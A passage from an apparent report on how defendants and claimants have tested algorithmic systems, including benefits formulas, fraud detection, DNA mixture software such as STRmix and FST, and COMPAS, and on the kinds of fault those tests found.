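Claimants in Idaho challenged a similar tool by examining how the state had built it. From 2011, assessors scored disabled people's needs on a form and copied the scores into a program that calculated each person's care budget. Some budgets fell by as much as 42%. The state called the formula a trade secret and refused to disclose it, and the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in 2012. The case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, came to cover more than 4,000 people.

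The lawsuit revealed that the state had discarded most of its original data because they were flawed, then built the formula from what was left. As Brown and colleagues recount, the judge found the remaining data too few and unrepresentative. The judge also saw a "high likelihood of human error" in the way assessors copied figures. The state knew it needed to update the tool every year to reflect current costs but had not done so. It also had no process for checking whether the budgets met people's needs.

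The court held that these failures were unconstitutional, and Idaho agreed to improve the tool. The findings are strong evidence that the state had no good reason to trust the tool's budgets, but they do not show how many budgets were too low, or by how much. To measure that, someone would have had to compare a sample of the budgets with careful individual assessments.

Krane's recount of the peaks in Francisco Ortiz's case was also a reanalysis of the operator's records, and it required neither a new DNA sample nor a copy of the program. It helped persuade the court to exclude STRmix's result.

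An operator's records can reveal an error rate when someone has checked individual decisions. In 2013 Michigan's unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, generated fraud accusations against about 48,000 people, five times as many as the system it replaced. A state review later found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. The state carried out this review rather than the people accused, and thousands had already faced accusations by then.

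People with no access to an operator's records can sometimes pool their own. Workers for the delivery company Shipt did this after it changed how it calculated their pay. They submitted their pay records to a shared calculator, which showed that many were earning less than they would have under the old formula. Workers who suspected a pay cut may have been more likely to take part, so the share of participants who lost money may differ from the share in the whole workforce.

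Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defence organisation, analysed records of ShotSpotter alerts in New York and found that police had confirmed a shooting after only a minority of them. This finding is a good reason to doubt an alert that no other evidence supports. The share of unconfirmed alerts isn't a false-alarm rate, because people may fire a gun and leave before police arrive, with no witness or cartridge case to confirm the shooting. Tests using sounds of known origin would avoid this problem.

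Non-experts have come closer to an adversarial evaluation in a research setting. In *End-User Audits* (2022), Michelle Lam and colleagues let people without technical training decide what to test in software that rates how toxic online comments are. The participants found problems that experts had already identified and some that had received less attention. For example, the software missed veiled forms of hate and flagged slurs reclaimed by the groups they once targeted. Toxicity has no agreed definition, so some of these results reflect disagreement with the software's standard rather than factual mistakes. The participants also had working access to the software, which many defendants and claimants lack.

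### What code reviews have found

There is less evidence about reading source code, partly because defendants rarely get to do it. Cen and colleagues identified 24 legal proceedings in which the parties disputed access to TrueAllele's code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21.

The review of FST is the best-known defence code review to have found something important, but the experts first noticed an unexpected result for pen B and then needed the code to explain it. Buckleton and colleagues argue that people usually find mistakes in DNA programs this way. They list 18 faults in released software, and in every case someone noticed a strange result or repeated a calculation before anyone located the fault in the code. Fourteen of the faults were in STRmix, and none of these came to light through a court case. Users or the developers noticed three during ordinary use and found the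 other 11 by recalculating intermediate results.

The list is a useful guide to how developers and laboratories find mistakes, but the team acknowledge that it is not a random sample. It is also weak evidence that defence reviews are ineffective, because few defence experts have had access to the code and those who did often had little time.

One fault on the list shows that an outside test can find a mistake that nobody had spotted by reading the code. Developers of STRmix and EuroForMix ran both programs on the same four-person mixtures. For a person who had contributed to one of the mixtures, STRmix gave a ratio of about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup>, while EuroForMix gave about 0.02, which favoured exclusion. The contributor's alleles were easy to see at one locus, so EuroForMix was clearly wrong. Its code was open to anyone, but the STRmix team struggled to see the mistake even after EuroForMix's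 developer had shown them where to look.

The developer quickly corrected the program. When the team reran 13 four-person mixtures, the ratios for 718 of 3,198 comparisons with non-contributors changed by a factor of more than 1,000. Earlier validation had missed the fault, probably because nobody had tested suitable four-person mixtures or looked closely enough at the results. A defendant with copies of two programs and a set of known mixtures could make the same kind of comparison.

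Some faults would be hard for any outsider to find. In 2014 a laboratory in Queensland, Australia, noticed that STRmix had given slightly different ratios for the same person in two parts of the program. The fault was rare and usually had a small effect. After STRmix's developers corrected it, the laboratory changed the ratio slightly in 23 cases and left it as reported in 37. Buckleton and colleagues doubt that a code review would have found the fault and think testing would probably have missed it too. An adversarial evaluation that counted false inclusions would have been unlikely to detect such small errors, but the errors would also have done little harm to most defendants.

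### Results that supported the software

A defendant's test can also show that a program works. A jury convicted Lydell Grant of a fatal 2010 stabbing in Houston, partly because analysts could not exclude him as a source of DNA from the victim's fingernails. Criminal Legal News reports that lawyers working to free Grant asked Cybergenetics to analyse the data with the program TrueAllele, which excluded him. Another laboratory then searched for the unidentified profile in the FBI's DNA database and found a match. The man it matched confessed, and a court released Grant on bail after nearly ten years in prison.

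The match and the confession are strong evidence that TrueAllele was right about Grant, after the earlier analysis had been inconclusive. One correct exclusion is weak evidence of how often the program links innocent people to a sample. But the case shows that defendants may need access to these programs to prove their innocence as well as to look for errors.

The defence's work in Paul Caneiro's case also supported the claim that STRmix ran as intended. The problem Christopher Godin exposed in court came from an analyst's decision, not the program.

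The FST results also partly vindicate that program. Defence experts had reason to suspect one of its functions, but in the published test that function did not increase the total number of false inclusions. FST would have passed if the team had agreed beforehand to fail it only for an increase in that number.

### Disputes that end before a test

Many challenges end before anyone tests the software. Cen and colleagues found that people often cannot get access to a system without evidence that it is faulty, which they need access to obtain. When court-ordered disclosure has revealed clear flaws, the cases have often settled. A settlement may compensate the people who sued but leave others without a published result to rely on.

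In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin defendant challenged a judge's use of a COMPAS risk score at sentencing. The defendant could see the score and check the personal information behind it, but he could not see how the program calculated it. In 2016 the state's supreme court decided that this was enough, partly because earlier studies had found COMPAS reasonably accurate. It also required future reports to warn judges that nobody had validated the score on Wisconsin's population. Loomis could have checked whether the program had his criminal record right, but he would have needed data on other Wisconsin defendants to find out whether its predictions were accurate there.

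Insurance disputes can stall at an earlier point. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a continuing lawsuit over an insurer's use of software, one issue is how much the software contributed to the insurer's decisions. Its error rate matters less if people made the decisions and gave its output little weight. But finding out how often staff departed from its recommendations would require the insurer's records.

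A lawyer can sometimes trace the error behind a decision without a lawsuit. WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* describes a disabled Michigan woman who lost her private insurance and was then refused Medicaid. Her lawyer helped overturn the refusal and attributed it to an IT error in the state's eligibility system, which the consulting firm Deloitte operates. The lawyer's explanation covers only her application, not how many other people the error affected.

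### The kinds of fault that recur

The cases involve four main kinds of fault. The table includes the earlier court cases in which the defence exposed a weakness, and counts a case twice if it involved two kinds.

| Kind of fault | Number of cases | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Use under untested conditions | 4 | Ortiz, Johnston, FST, Idaho |
| Error by users | 3 | Ortiz, Caneiro, Idaho |
| Wrong coding | 2 | Arkansas, Michigan Medicaid |
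| Misfit with the legal rule | 1 | Supplemental Security Income |

The most common finding is that a system had not been tested under the conditions in which it was used. The missing tests concerned DNA mixtures with miscounted contributors in Ortiz's case and relatives in Johnston's. New York's laboratory changed FST without repeating its validation study. Idaho's data did not represent the people whose budgets the tool would set. Jin and colleagues found similar gaps in laboratories' validation reports, so the pattern is not limited to cases that lawyers chose to fight. The gaps in these four cases mean that nobody knew how well the systems worked, but they do not show that the systems worked badly.

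The evidence of user error is less direct. Nobody could establish for certain that the analyst in Ortiz's case had miscounted, and the analyst in Caneiro's case, who made the exclusion by eye, was following the laboratory's rules at the time. The judge in the Idaho case found that copying mistakes were likely but did not count them.

The Arkansas case provides the strongest evidence of a coding error, because the software company admitted making a mistake with cerebral palsy. The evidence from Michigan is weaker because it depends on the lawyer's explanation. FST's hidden function does not count as a coding error here, because it did what its programmers intended.

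Upturn gives the only specific example of a system that did not follow the legal rule. People who received Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for disabled and older people on low incomes, had their own payments wrongly counted against them. The New York Legal Assistance Group sued because the Social Security Administration was not correcting the problem. Brown and colleagues also report that benefits tools in some states added conditions that the law did not require. A claimant can expose this kind of fault by comparing one decision with the written rule, if the operator reveals which facts the program used.
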